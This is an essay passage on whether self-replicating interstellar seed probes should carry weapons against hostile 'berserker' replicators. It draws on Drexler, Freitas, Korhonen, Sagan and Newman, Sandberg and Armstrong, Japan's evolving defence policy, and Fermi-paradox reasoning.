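In *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned of microscopic machines that could copy themselves by consuming the living world. He thought walls would stop simple ones, but that no fixed wall would hold against "large-scale, organized malice". He proposed active shields, automated defences that would hunt down dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt bacteria.

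He described a shield against nuclear missiles to show how a defence could protect without threatening. When sensors in orbit detect a thousand launches, a computer identifies them as a first strike, and lasers or homing projectiles attack the missiles. The system fires only at massive attacks, so nobody can use it to start a war or blockade space. It cannot distinguish its builders' missiles from anyone else's, and generals do not control it day to day. Other countries may inspect key designs, components and production steps.

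Drexler expected defenders to benefit from prepared positions, stockpiles and local knowledge, but he conceded that dangerous replicators "will be far simpler to design than systems that can thwart them". He also assumed the first power to master the technology would, if necessary, use its lead to stop opponents from catching up. The shields would then face only the forces an enemy could gather in secret inside protected territory. The harmless shield therefore depends on a power that is itself dangerous. A seed has no such protector, and a berserker can gather its forces openly on a distant comet.

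A critic writing in Nanotechnology Now (2004) called the concept "seemingly suicidal" but struggled to find a better one. When Bostrom (1997) asked on a mailing list whether shields could work against an enemy with nanotechnology, Anders Sandberg answered that they were feasible but unlikely to be perfect. Someone in the exchange also pointed out that a defender is vulnerable to anyone who knows its defences. This is a problem for Drexler, because the inspections that reassure a rival also produce plans that a berserker could steal.

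The rule for when a shield fires is also a problem. If it fires only at attacks of at least a thousand missiles, it won't stop a lone berserker, but if the threshold is lowered to include single ships, it may kill a harmless visitor.

### Freitas on catching replicators early

Freitas, who had designed the self-reproducing starship in 1980, later calculated how such a fight might go on Earth. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000) estimates that a machine able to eat living matter might copy itself in 100 seconds and, in theory, consume the biosphere in about three hours. But copying gives off heat, so machines working at that speed would be detected at once. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months, and he expected climate monitoring to notice warming of roughly that size immediately. Still slower ones could escape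 thermal detection but would take many years, during which patrols could find them by sampling soil, air and water.

Freitas wanted defenders manufactured and in position beforehand, and preferably unable to copy themselves. He split a malicious attack into a Build phase, when the replicators multiply quietly, and a Destroy phase, when they stop copying and do their damage. During the Build phase, defenders have their stockpile, need not reproduce while fighting, and can wreck a machine with less effort than the enemy spends building it. In the Destroy phase, only the stockpile remains fully effective. To stop the attackers' total mass from growing, the defenders need a mass of at least

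*M*(defenders) = (*t*/τ) × *M*(attackers)

where *t* is the time a defender takes to find and disable one attacker, and τ is the time an attacker takes to copy itself. If *t* is 10 seconds and τ is 1,000 seconds, one tonne of defenders can hold 100 tonnes of attackers steady.

In one of his scenarios, solar-powered replicators fill the air, and defenders descend through it carrying pieces of a very fine net. Releasing an 88-kg load at each of a million sites could sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. Ray Kurzweil, by contrast, thought defenders would still need self-replicating machines, according to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*. A seed can combine the two approaches by using a self-copying factory to build interceptors that cannot replicate, so someone who steals an interceptor cannot use it to make more.

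The point about heat should hold in space, where a working factory would be warmer than the comets around it. The formula is less favourable to fixed defences, because in space *t* includes the journey to the target, and no number of defenders that stay on their own moon can disable a factory among the comets. Freitas's advice to engage the enemy during the Build phase therefore supports weapons that can travel as well as his surveillance and stockpiles.

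### What a seed could carry

Galtung's standard suggests a test. Suppose a hostile intelligence takes over the seed and can rewrite all its software but change none of its hardware. The seed's equipment fails the test if the intelligence could then use it to destroy something outside a zone the seed has declared around its moon. The test excludes the seed's factory, which could eventually build new weapons, because every seed has a factory whether or not it is armed.

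Sensors such as telescopes and infrared detectors pass the test of being useless for conquest. They hurt nobody, and a seed can share their data with its neighbours. A seed could also use them to find targets for a long-range weapon, but that is a reason to rule out the weapon rather than the sensors.

Decoys are another defence that cannot be used to conquer. Heated dummies that resemble the factory make an attacker waste shots. They should never resemble interceptors, or a rival will count more weapons than the seed has.

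A debris screen is a cloud of gravel or dust placed in the path of a fast projectile. The projectile's own speed supplies the energy that breaks it up. The screen cannot be used to conquer if it stays close to the seed's moon, but spreading it across the approaches to the planet would amount to a blockade, and it would hit friendly ships as readily as hostile ones.

Mobility is harder to judge. Small engines that move equipment around the moon pass the test, but the engine that brought the seed there does not. Freitas's 443-tonne SEED package, at 12% of light speed, carries as much energy as about 69,000 megatons of TNT. Any ship that can cross between the stars can destroy a habitat by hitting it without braking. A seed could dismantle its engine after landing, but it would need new engines to send out its copies. No self-replicating starship can pass the test permanently, so supporters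 of this view have to settle for a seed that has no such engine most of the time.

Short-range interceptors can meet this standard if limited fuel keeps them close to base, as the web was meant to do for mobile forces in Germany. An interceptor launched from Jupiter's moon Callisto, for example, needs a burst of roughly 4 km/s to escape both the moon and the planet. If its tanks and engine allow only 3 km/s, it can meet attackers near Callisto but cannot fly directly to another planet. It might still escape slowly through a series of swings past Jupiter's other moons, so the design would have to guard against that too, perhaps with parts that soon wear out.

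Long-range lasers could be used to conquer, because a beam doesn't stop at the edge of a zone and can burn a rival's equipment at the same distance as an attacker. A laser with a small mirror might be acceptable because its beam loses focus sooner, provided the seed has no larger mirror to attach to it.

### Japan's limits and how they moved

Limits on equipment reassure neighbours only while they last. Japan has kept a pledge to renounce war alongside armed forces for some 70 years. The pledge is in its 1947 constitution, which successive governments have read as allowing self-defence, and Japan set up the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. Its "exclusively defence-oriented policy" allows force only after an attack, and limits both the response and the forces to the minimum needed. Governments have ruled out intercontinental missiles, long-range bombers and attack aircraft carriers. Møller cited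 Japan as a state whose law bars aggression, and argued that defensive equipment is still useful if neighbours are not completely sure the law will hold.

Japanese law always allowed more than the country's forces could do. In 1956 the government told parliament that striking enemy missile bases could count as self-defence if there was no other way to stop an attack, but for decades Japan left such strikes to the United States. A 2015 law then let Japan use force when an attack on a close partner threatens its survival.

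In December 2022, Japan's new National Security Strategy said that missile defences alone could no longer fully cope with the threat, and that the country would acquire a "counterstrike capability". The government decided to buy 400 American Tomahawk cruise missiles, with a range of about 1,600 km, and to extend the range of its own Type 12 missile from about 200 km to about 1,000 km. It still described the policy as exclusively defence-oriented and ruled out pre-emptive strikes.

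Japan's limits on its military have continued to change. In 2025 the defence ministry chose a base in Kumamoto, within 1,000 km of the Chinese coast, for the first longer-range Type 12 missiles, with deployment due by March 2026. Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, brought forward by two years the target of spending 2% of national output on defence, and set a deadline of the end of 2026 for revising the strategy again.

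Other countries reacted to the 2022 decision according to their relations with Japan. The United States welcomed it. South Korea said that any Japanese strike on the Korean peninsula would need its consent. China accused Japan of exaggerating the Chinese threat to excuse a build-up, and North Korea called the strategy a policy of aggression. In November 2025, Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the condition set in the 2015 law. China responded with economic pressure and told the United Nations that it would treat armed Japanese intervention as aggression.

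Japan is an imperfect model for a seed, because it has a powerful ally and a public that can vote its government out. Still, the wording of its pledge hardly changed while the range of its own missile grew fivefold. A rival would learn more about a seed from regular inspections of its equipment than from repeated pledges.

### A berserker next door

Even if a purely local defence stops every shot, the enemy can keep building launchers, which is why Japan wants counterstrikes. This is also the main objection to relying on such a defence against berserkers, since one out of range among the comets can build more until it is strong enough to win.

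An advantage in defence only delays defeat if the berserker keeps growing and the seed's defences do not. Suppose the two start with equal strength, the berserker doubles every *T* years, and an attacker needs *k* times the defender's strength to win. The seed is then safe for *T* × log₂*k* years. A common rule of thumb for land battles puts *k* at three, so if *T* is ten years, the seed is safe for about 16 years. If *k* were 100, it would be safe for about 66.

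Proponents reply that the seed can grow too. If its defences double as fast as the berserker does, it keeps its advantage, but only until it runs out of material inside its zone. The berserker can mine the rest of the planetary system.

A better reply is for the seed and its copies to spread peacefully through the whole system, so that the berserker has nowhere nearby to settle. They could protect each settlement with short-range defences, much as the German planners wanted to cover their country with a web. A berserker that landed on any comet would then be inside a settlement's defensive zone, and the defenders could remove it without invading anyone. But the seed would have to claim the entire system, which would leave no free rock for a rival that arrived later. Møller classed an extended defence perimeter as "rather offensive" on much the same grounds, because it takes in territory that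 belongs to others.

Several parties could instead share a long-range force that none of them can use alone. Møller accepted that countries with duties to defend others need some forces capable of attack, and he noted that mixing national contingents had made NATO less able to launch an offensive. One seed might hold the engines for a hunting craft and another the guidance system. But if both seeds are copies of the same design, the same fault could corrupt both. A rival would be a more independent partner, though probably too far away to agree in time.

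These arrangements take time to set up, and until its factory is finished, a seed has only the defences it brought. If a berserker lands among the comets before then, a seed that obeys the design rules can only watch it multiply and warn others.

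## The case for weapons that can retaliate and hunt replicators

A seed with long-range weapons could attack a berserker among the comets while there was still only one, and it could retaliate if someone at a distant star attacked it. Supporters make two arguments for such weapons, each concerning a different enemy. The first is deterrence, which is aimed at rivals. They have something to lose and may hold back if they fear retaliation, so deterrence succeeds if the seed never fires. The second is suppression, which requires the seed to use its weapons to destroy berserkers before they multiply.

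### Deterrence between stars

Cold War strategists used the term second strike for the ability to hit back after absorbing an attack. Missile submarines provided it, because an enemy could destroy every city and airfield without finding them. In *MAD with Aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) asked whether fear of retaliation would also restrain civilizations around different stars ("MAD" stands for mutual assured destruction). He imagined a civilization that detects a neighbour and considers destroying it before it can become dangerous. American planners once reasoned this way about the Soviet Union. In 1954 a study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to deliberately bring on a war before the Soviet arsenal grew too large.

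Korhonen thought the attacker should hold back, because it could not be sure of destroying everything that might strike back. Even if the galaxy held a million evenly spread civilizations, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart, so an attack at nearly light speed would arrive at least 400 years after the events that prompted it. By then the victim might have settled other stars or overtaken the attacker's technology. Or it might only have looked weak, because a suspicious civilization could set up primitive-looking decoys to draw out aggressors.

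Survivors of an attack are another danger to the aggressor. Five thousand people whose numbers grew by 1% a year would reach seven billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen wrote 700 years, which would take growth of about 2%.) Other civilizations might also see the attack, decide that they could be next, and strike the aggressor first.

Korhonen combined these risks in a formula:

*P*(punished) = 1 − *P*(identified) × *P*(hit) × *P*(destroyed) × *P*(no avenger)

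The four probabilities on the right are that the attacker has identified the right targets, that it hits them hard enough, that it permanently ends the victim's ability to retaliate, and that no third civilization is able and willing to step in. If the attacker is 95% sure of each, its chance of being punished is 18.5%. At 90%, the chance is 34%. To reduce it to 1%, the attacker would have to be about 99.75% sure of each.

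These figures are probably too high, because the formula counts any failed step as a punishment. Korhonen acknowledged that survivors may lack the means to retaliate, or may prefer not to draw attention to themselves again. But a modest risk may be enough to deter an attack. He cited an analysis of Russian and American forces that treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as an adequate deterrent. From this and similar cases, he guessed that threatening 1% to 10% of a civilization's total could deter it. A single fast starship could do more damage than that to a civilization living on a single planet.

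A newly landed seed is much easier to destroy than the civilizations Korhonen had in mind. On Freitas's schedule, it spends 500 years building its factory, all on one moon. A rival 200 light-years away that saw it land and attacked at nearly light speed would arrive about 400 years after the landing, before the factory was finished. The seed could not retaliate, though sibling probes around other stars might be able to.

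Rivals might still have a motive to attack an unarmed seed. Korhonen reasoned that nobody gains security by destroying a neighbour that can never be a threat, but a seed can't easily claim to be permanently harmless. Tipler pointed out in 1980 that a von Neumann probe never becomes obsolete, because its makers can radio it instructions for "the latest devices" after it arrives (quoted in *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-replicating machines). Those devices could be weapons. Supporters of retaliation can therefore argue that rivals will fear the seeds anyway, so the seeds may as well be able to hit back, although visible weapons could make the fear worse.

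Deciding what the seeds should hit is harder. Korhonen dismissed worries about disproportionate retaliation because he was discussing attacks meant to exterminate a whole species. Losing one seed is a far smaller injury, and burning a rival's inhabited worlds in return would be grossly disproportionate. The seeds could aim only at the launchers that fired on them, but they would need better information to do so. Korhonen noted that old intelligence hardly matters to an attacker who just wants to do as much damage as possible, but it could lead the seeds to hit neighbouring habitats they were trying to spare.

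Distance does make retaliation safer in one way. Weapons take decades or centuries to arrive, so nobody has to keep forces on alert or decide within minutes whether a warning is real. The siblings could spend 50 years investigating before they retaliated.

### When nobody knows who fired

An investigation may not find the culprit. *Colder Wars*, an essay on the pseudonymous writer Gwern's website, describes a possible second strike by a fleet that waits silently in deep space, listening for a regular signal from home. If the signal stops, the fleet sets off for revenge, but it has to know whom to attack. On Earth, satellites can trace a missile to its launch site, and isotopes in the fallout show which country made the bomb. In space, an attacker could secretly enter the outer part of its victim's planetary system and push a comet inwards. Investigators could tell from the wreckage only that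 the comet was local. An attacker could also steal a comet from one civilization and throw it at another, which might then retaliate against the wrong party. The essay concludes that deterrence will fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are "nigh-guaranteed".

That conclusion is too strong if the victim can see attackers coming. The essay accepts that telescopes can spot ships from very far away, and an attacker has to reach the victim's comets before it can push one. A ship like Freitas's would brake for about four years with its engine lit. Still, doubt about who attacked weakens deterrence. For example, if victims and witnesses could identify the attacker only a quarter of the time, Korhonen's 18.5% chance of punishment would fall below 5%.

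Doubt is even worse for the pledge. A seed that retaliates against the wrong star has attacked first, whatever it believed at the time. If others know it will retaliate, one of them can start a war by framing a neighbour. A fleet that launches when a signal stops could also launch because a transmitter broke. To keep its pledge, an armed seed would have to hold its fire until the evidence was strong, so an attacker who hid well would have less to fear.

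### Enemies that threats cannot reach

Korhonen assumed that all civilizations weigh risks against benefits, and he left attacks driven by ideology or carelessness out of his analysis. He thought even irrationally aggressive civilizations could probably be deterred, but conceded that some might regard extermination as a sacred duty and accept the risk. He did not discuss berserkers, but his assumption shows why they would be difficult to deter.

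A threat works only if it targets something the other side wants to keep. A berserker built to kill may not value its own survival, and if its makers are long dead, as in Saberhagen's stories, it has no home to threaten. Destroying one of a million copies barely affects the rest. A replicator that consumes everything in its path without noticing who lives there is no easier to deter. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Berezin, 2018) compares such an expansion to a construction crew demolishing an anthill.

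A berserker could still be cautious if it had to survive to finish its work. In a 1996 mailing-list exchange with Forrest Bishop, Robin Hanson pointed out that a new civilization might be bait, and that anyone who attacked it might reveal their position to a stronger enemy. Each potential attacker would also prefer that another spend the resources and take the risk. A calculating berserker might therefore leave a seed alone for a long time. But it would be waiting for better odds, and could use the time to make more copies of itself. Supporters of weapons therefore argue for suppressing such an enemy rather than relying on deterrence.

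### Sagan and Newman's rule

Sagan and Newman made the best-known version of the argument for suppression in their reply to Tipler, *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they calculated that one probe's descendants, multiplying exponentially, could turn the galaxy's whole mass into copies within 2 million years. Freitas's ship would have to double just over 100 times to match the mass of the galaxy's stars, so 2 million years allows nearly 20,000 years per doubling. Real probes would run short of usable material long before they finished. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) notes that Sagan and Newman assumed much faster copying than Tipler had.

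They concluded that any species clever enough to build such machines would see the danger and refrain. According to Berezin, they also argued that it would try to destroy "any other life that does not impose the same restrictions on itself". The first claim alone fails Brin's test of non-exclusiveness because it depends on every civilization making the same choice. The second removes that requirement if the prudent civilizations hunt down the exceptions.

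Tipler had already answered part of this in his 1980 paper, which, as Wiley notes, proposed building limits on copying into the probes. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler, 2007), he added that the fear of losing control is not an objection specific to probes, because someone who sends a radio message cannot control what strangers do with it, and no species can control what its distant descendants become. The comparison with radio is weak, because a message does no harm unless someone acts on it, while a probe can keep copying itself with only an asteroid for material. The comparison with descendants is better, but it shows only that the danger is hard to avoid, not that it is small.

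Neither reply contains much about whether hunting would work, but Tipler's remarks on government are relevant. He argued that the speed of light makes a galaxy-wide government impossible, so nobody could stop an expanding species from using up the galaxy's matter. Hunters could manage without a government if each applied the same rule independently. But they could not consult one another about doubtful cases, so each would have to decide alone what counted as uncontrolled growth. Berezin was more pessimistic. He thought one bad actor was enough to ruin any restraint, and that nobody could prevent such actors from appearing across interstellar distances.

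The prey always survived in Forgan's simulations, which seems to support the pessimists, but the simulations do not cover a hunter that mines its own raw material. Like the predators in Chen and colleagues' model, such a hunter could drive its targets to extinction. If it also copied itself, though, a fault in its targeting would turn it into a berserker.

### Why hunters want to strike early

Berserkers are easiest to suppress at the start. In this illustration, a berserker lands among a seed's comets and its numbers double every ten years. The seed immediately starts building ten hunting craft a year. Each craft can attack one berserker, has a 99% chance of destroying it, and does not survive the attempt.

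| Years after landing | Berserkers | Hunting craft built | Chance that no berserker survives one attack each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 200 | 96% |
| 50 | 32 | 500 | 72% |
| 80 | 256 | 800 | 8% |
| 100 | 1,024 | 1,000 | practically zero |

Each time the berserkers double in number, the force needed to remove them also doubles. After a century, they outnumber all the craft that the seed could have built. Building 20 craft a year instead of 10 would delay this by only about 11 years.

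The last column declines sooner than the seed's numerical advantage does. The seed can send extra craft after any survivors it finds, but a single survivor it misses can restore the whole population within a century. Korhonen's argument that nobody can be sure of destroying a scattered civilization, because some may survive, therefore also applies to hunters trying to destroy a scattered berserker population.

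Help from another star would usually come too late. If the nearest hunters are ten light-years away, the news takes ten years to reach them, and at a tenth of light speed they need another 100 years to arrive. By then there are 2,048 berserkers. Every extra light-year adds 11 years to the delay and more than doubles the force required. Hunting fast replicators therefore works only if the hunters are already in the same planetary system.

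The urgency largely disappears if replicators are slow. If a berserker takes 1,000 years to double, as Freitas's ship does, hunters from ten light-years away arrive while it is still building its first factory. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. Stone (2026), in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that hostile self-replicating spacecraft may be easy to defend against unless someone releases them into uninhabited space, where they have time to grow. This is a reason to watch empty systems as well as settled ones.

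Even with fast replicators, the table does not support firing on sight. The number of craft the seed needs rises from one at landing to four in year 20, by which time it has built 200. Waiting those two decades lowers its chance of destroying every berserker from 99% to 96%, but gives it time to hail the newcomer, inspect it closely and ask neighbours whether they have lost a probe. This assumes that the seed's factory is already running.

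### Enforcers and shared norms

If each seed decides for itself whom to hunt, one seed's mistake can start a war. The job could instead go to a single authority, which Stone considers as a way to stop civilizations from causing disasters that could destroy a galaxy. Everyone would accept a limit on how much matter and energy they could own, set below the amount needed to cause such a disaster. Only an enforcer could own more, so it could overpower anyone who exceeded the limit. It would have to spread its forces widely enough to respond quickly but keep them concentrated enough to win.

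Stone proposes that a council might program and oversee the enforcer, but concedes that it could still become corrupt, drift from its original values or cause the disaster itself. Stone also describes an authority that monitors communications, draws borders and eliminates those who expand too far as "in deep tension with free will". A hunting seed poses the same dangers, but the enforcer poses them on a larger scale because nobody else would be strong enough to correct it if it went wrong.

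The limit on ownership would also do little against berserkers. Stone's proposal deals with disasters that take enormous amounts of energy to cause, and for that purpose assumes that self-replicating spacecraft are no threat. A berserker starts as one machine, far below any limit on resources, and might be impossible to remove by the time it exceeded the limit. An enforcer meant to stop berserkers would have to police copying, so it would need to inspect every factory that could build a starship.

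A second proposal relies on shared norms. If one party broke the limit, several others would join forces to contain it, partly to stop it from dominating them. This avoids creating one all-powerful enforcer, and Korhonen cites simulations of international relations in which aggressive states do worse in the long run than peaceful, vigilant ones that cooperate. But allies many light-years away would seldom arrive in time to save a victim. Stone adds that a few civilizations could ignore the limit and pool their resources, and that this would probably happen often among billions of civilizations. Hanson's point about the burden applies to hunters too, because each coalition member would prefer that another took the losses and revealed its position.

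Stone also reports Jacob Watts's suggestion to separate watching from fighting. A monitoring system built into everyone's infrastructure would look only for signs of a forbidden project and delete everything else it saw. It would have little power beyond alerting others. Seeds could similarly share sensor data while only a few carried weapons. An armed seed would then need evidence from its unarmed neighbours before it fired, at least where they were close enough to supply it in time.

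All these schemes are harder to set up if other civilizations already exist. The enforcer would have to dominate them or negotiate with them, and Stone expects shared norms to face even greater obstacles among species with no common history. A civilization's designers could agree on rules for their own seeds before launch, but they could not assume that a rival would accept those rules.

### Hunting under a pledge of peace

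Retaliation fits the pledge reasonably well, since a seed that hits back at a known attacker has not attacked first. Hunting does not fit unless the designers stretch self-defence to cover attacks the seed only expects. If the seed destroys a factory on an unclaimed comet, an observer who did not expect an attack from that factory will think the seed has killed a peaceful settler.

The observer might be right, because dangerous arrivals may be rare. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 silent newcomers are berserkers, and that the seed's test correctly identifies 90% of them but also mistakes 10% of the harmless ones for berserkers. The seed would then strike 45 berserkers and 95 harmless visitors, so about two-thirds of its strikes would hit the innocent. If it struck only those that a second, independent test of the same accuracy also identified as berserkers, it would hit about 40 berserkers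 and ten harmless visitors. That is a great improvement, but it would delay strikes by a few years, and one strike in five would still be an unprovoked killing.

Designers could write an exception into the pledge and announce it in advance. The seed might promise never to attack first, except against a machine that ignores repeated warnings and keeps copying itself. This would at least make the seed's conduct predictable, but it would also impose a rule on strangers who never agreed to it, may not understand the warnings, and may have as much right to the comet as the seed does. Witnesses who reason as Korhonen describes could see the seed as the aggressor and attack it before it attacked them.

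Sagan and Newman's rule is even more awkward for the seed, because the seed is a self-replicating machine that spreads from star to star. A civilization that followed the rule strictly would destroy it on sight, whatever it had pledged. As Berezin words it, the rule applies only to replicators that refuse to restrain their growth, so a seed with a firm limit on copying might be spared. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* makes a similar reply to Sagan and Newman, predicting that advanced AI would replicate slowly and in ways that others could audit. Ellery's editorial *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022) envisages settling the galaxy in 24 generations, with no probe making more than 48 copies.

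But to observers at another star, a probe that will stop after 48 copies looks the same as one that will never stop, until it reaches the limit. A probe armed for hunting would also have reason to exceed its limit, because it can keep up with a multiplying enemy only by multiplying its own weapons. Two peaceful civilizations that adopted Sagan and Newman's rule could each see the other's hunters multiplying, conclude that they were out of control, and open fire.

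## How likely it is that berserkers exist or will exist

A seed needs anti-berserker weapons only if it is likely enough to meet a berserker. That chance is *b* in the crude rule for weighing weapons. With the other values in the rule's first example, weapons help the seed survive only if *b* is above 2%. Nobody can measure *b*. Berserkers may already exist and explain why the galaxy is silent, or someone may build the first one later.

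### What berserkers must do to keep a galaxy silent

Brin had shown that deadly probes were consistent with what astronomers see. *Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013), a poster for Britain's National Astronomy Meeting, used game theory to examine how the scenario would work.

Berserkers can explain the silence only if they are close enough to every new civilization to notice it and strong enough to destroy it. They must also strike before it sends out probes, because a single probe that escaped could fill the galaxy with copies of itself. And they must do this for billions of years without becoming conspicuous.

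The first condition sets a minimum density. Suppose berserkers are scattered at random, with ρ of them per unit of volume, and each can detect a civilization within a distance *r*. The average number in range of a new civilization is

*k* = (4/3)π*r*³ρ

and the chance that none is in range is e^(−*k*). The density needed for a given *k* is therefore

ρ = 3*k* / (4π*r*³)

If berserkers can detect a new civilization from 50 AU away (50 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, well beyond Neptune), it takes about 7.4 of them per planetary system to miss only about one new civilization in 1,600. If their range is one parsec, the same coverage takes about 1.8 berserkers per cubic parsec, or about 17 per star by Hart's count of nearby stars. Stationing berserkers inside planetary systems therefore takes fewer machines than scattering them between stars.

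The requirement rises to about 63,000 per system if a civilization launches many probes and each probe needs its own interceptor. Reliability would be a bigger problem than material. Even if every interceptor were as heavy as Freitas's ten-million-tonne ship, 63,000 of them would have the mass of an asteroid about 8 km across. But guarding 100 billion stars this way would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ machines, so even one serious fault per 10¹⁵ copies would produce several defective berserkers. A defective one might ignore a new civilization or attack other berserkers.

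Timing is harder still. In Sandberg and Armstrong's model of pre-emption, the time a civilization takes to launch its own probes has a median of 200 years and a spread, σ, of 0.25. If the logarithm of that time follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of civilizations take between 156 and 257 years. The chance that a given civilization has launched before a strike at year 100 is then

Φ(ln(100/200) / 0.25) = Φ(−2.77) ≈ 0.28%

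where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. That looks safe enough for the berserkers, but among 1,000 civilizations the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − (1 − 0.0028)^1000 ≈ 94%

Striking sooner lowers the chance that at least one civilization escapes, to about 12% at year 80 and about 1 in 70,000 at year 50. These figures depend heavily on how much civilizations vary in their speed of development. If σ is 0.5 instead of 0.25, the chance that at least one escapes a strike at year 50 rises to 94%.

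Berserkers can strike quickly only from nearby. One that reacts to radio and travels at a tenth of light speed needs 11 years per light-year of distance to receive a signal and reach its source. It must be within about nine light-years to strike within 100 years, or within 4.5 to strike within 50. Berserkers that keep the galaxy silent therefore have to be in or next to almost every planetary system, including ours.

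### Why armed neighbours keep building

Sandberg and Armstrong also simulated two species of probes competing for the same resources. Each species gained by building more probes, and both kept building until they had used up the resources.

In a simple model, two sides each have material for 100 probes, and each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of all the probes. If both have built ten, the odds are even. If one side builds ten more, its chance rises to two in three, and the other must also build ten more to restore even odds. If this continues, both sides end up with 100 probes and the same even odds they started with.

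This is discouraging for any armed coexistence. A seed could keep its pledge never to attack first and still have to turn most of its moon into weapons. A seed meant to build a settlement would also be at a disadvantage, because it needs some of the material for that, while a berserker may be able to use all of its material for weapons. Two sides could avoid this buildup by agreeing to limit their arsenals, but a berserker has no reason to agree.

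The result also makes berserkers a less convincing explanation of the silence. Competing fleets that consumed whole planetary systems would probably be visible from far away. For the galaxy to look untouched, a single line of berserkers must have eliminated all its competitors and then stopped growing.

Hanson (*Beware general visible prey*, 2015) doubted that even this arrangement would last. He expected some berserkers to try switching to rapid growth within a region they seemed to control. Some attempts would fail, but the others would have little chance of stopping one that got far enough. The makers of the first berserkers might not have included such a strategy, though he did not think this likely enough to matter much. His argument is weaker against machines that copy their instructions almost perfectly and have no goal except killing, since they would gain nothing by growing once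 they covered the galaxy.

### Other ways to explain the silence

A galaxy can be dangerous and quiet without containing any berserkers. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggested that species from different planets meet fairly often, and that the conspicuous ones tend to be wiped out or driven into hiding. Inhabited planets are so far apart that a hunter may never find one unless its inhabitants give themselves away. Over time, selection would leave mostly species that are hard to notice, either because they are hiding deliberately or because they never tried to travel or make contact.

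Kent saw a difficulty with this idea. If species A destroys species B, species C can infer from B's sudden silence that a hunter is nearby. C may then attack A, but D may be watching C. If the fear of being seen deters every hunter, a species can broadcast safely, and the idea no longer explains the galaxy's silence. Kent answered that species would vary in caution. Some would attack anything conspicuous, some would first watch for other hunters, and the rest would stay hidden. He admitted that nobody could predict the mixture or show that it would leave the galaxy quiet, and claimed only that the idea was plausible enough to take seriously.

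Kent's hunters differ from berserkers because they have homes to lose, so a seed might deter them. But he also pointed out that a species which normally hides may destroy a conspicuous neighbour before that neighbour attracts hunters to the area. A seed that brakes for four years with its engine lit and then builds starships would be very conspicuous, so it could be in danger even if *b* is zero. Firing weapons would make it more conspicuous.

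In *Fermi's Paradox*, a review of proposed solutions, Ćirković (2009) agreed with Brin that deadly probes alone could explain the silence. Ćirković also cited calculations that Earth-like planets are typically about 1.9 billion years older than Earth, so there has been time for this to happen.

He nevertheless preferred what he called phase-transition models, in which events such as gamma-ray bursts, enormous explosions of radiation, set back the evolution of life across much of the galaxy at once. If the last setback was recent enough, no civilization has had time to spread. Like the berserker explanation, this one relies on a single shared cause, but astronomers partly understand how that cause might work, whereas the behaviour of berserkers is guesswork.

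If Ćirković is right, berserkers are less likely to exist now, but the future may be more dangerous. In his model, the galaxy goes from nearly empty to full of intelligent life within the time it takes to colonize it. Many civilizations would then become able to build berserkers at around the same time.

Other explanations for the silence don't involve a catastrophe. Kowald expects probes to wear out before they get far, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* proposes that machine civilizations may expand in ways that are hard to see. Because there are so many possible explanations, the silence alone doesn't make berserkers probable.

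### What our own survival can tell us

Earth's survival is some evidence against berserkers, but only against those nearby. Strong radio signals have been leaving Earth for roughly a century. At a tenth of light speed, only a berserker that started within about nine light-years would have had time to detect them and get here, and one that started farther away could still be on its way.

Earth's survival is stronger evidence against berserkers that attack any living planet than against more selective ones. Earth's atmosphere has contained detectable oxygen for about two billion years, and a machine travelling at a tenth of light speed could cross the galaxy in about a million years. A machine that looked for oxygen would therefore have had ample time to reach us.

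However, observer selection weakens this evidence. If berserkers had sterilized Earth a billion years ago, nobody would be here to notice. Any civilization that can examine its own history has survived, no matter how many others have died.

How strongly our survival counts as evidence against berserkers depends on how we reason about being observers. Suppose that in a safe galaxy all 1,000 civilizations are still alive a century after discovering radio, while in a hunted galaxy berserkers have killed 990 of the 1,000 by then. Both galaxies contain civilizations that have survived the century. If we consider only that somebody like us exists, our survival favours neither galaxy. If we instead treat ourselves as a random pick from all the civilizations that ever discovered radio, our survival is 100 times as likely in the safe galaxy. Philosophers disagree about which method is right.

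An empty sky is also weak evidence against anything that spreads very fast. A contributor to the online discussion *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means unfriendly artificial intelligence) pointed out that people can ask these questions only on worlds that an expanding civilization has not yet consumed. If the expansion moves at almost the speed of light, its first visible sign arrives only shortly before the machines do. Machines launched from 10,000 light-years away would arrive about 90,000 years after the light from their launch if they travelled at a tenth of light speed, but only about 100 years after it at 99% of light speed.

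The same reasoning extends to other galaxies. *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) describes Kipping's model in terms of "infected" and "uninfected" galaxies. In the model, every observer like us lives in a galaxy that is still uninfected, however many others are infected. The fact that our galaxy is uninfected therefore cannot rule out launches elsewhere.

Still, observer selection does not make every version of the berserker hypothesis plausible. Berserkers numerous enough to silence the whole galaxy should already be close to Earth. If they respond to radio signals, they have had about a century to act on ours. Supporters have to say that we are among the few civilizations the berserkers missed, that the berserkers are waiting for a later sign of danger, or that the attack is already on its way.

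### Stross's griefers

Even if no berserkers exist today, somebody could release them later. In 2015 the science fiction writer Charles Stross suggested that a single civilization of "griefers", a gaming term for players who enjoy ruining the game for others, could do this with one self-replicating probe.

The Week's *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick* describes how the griefers could program a probe to find planetary systems with plenty of material and turn the planets into a Matrioshka brain, a swarm of solar-powered computers that captures all the star's light. The swarm would then search nearby stars for signs of life, such as oxygen or artificial radio signals. If it found any, it would fire a Nicoll-Dyson beam, which combines many lasers powered by the star's entire output and has a range of hundreds of light-years.

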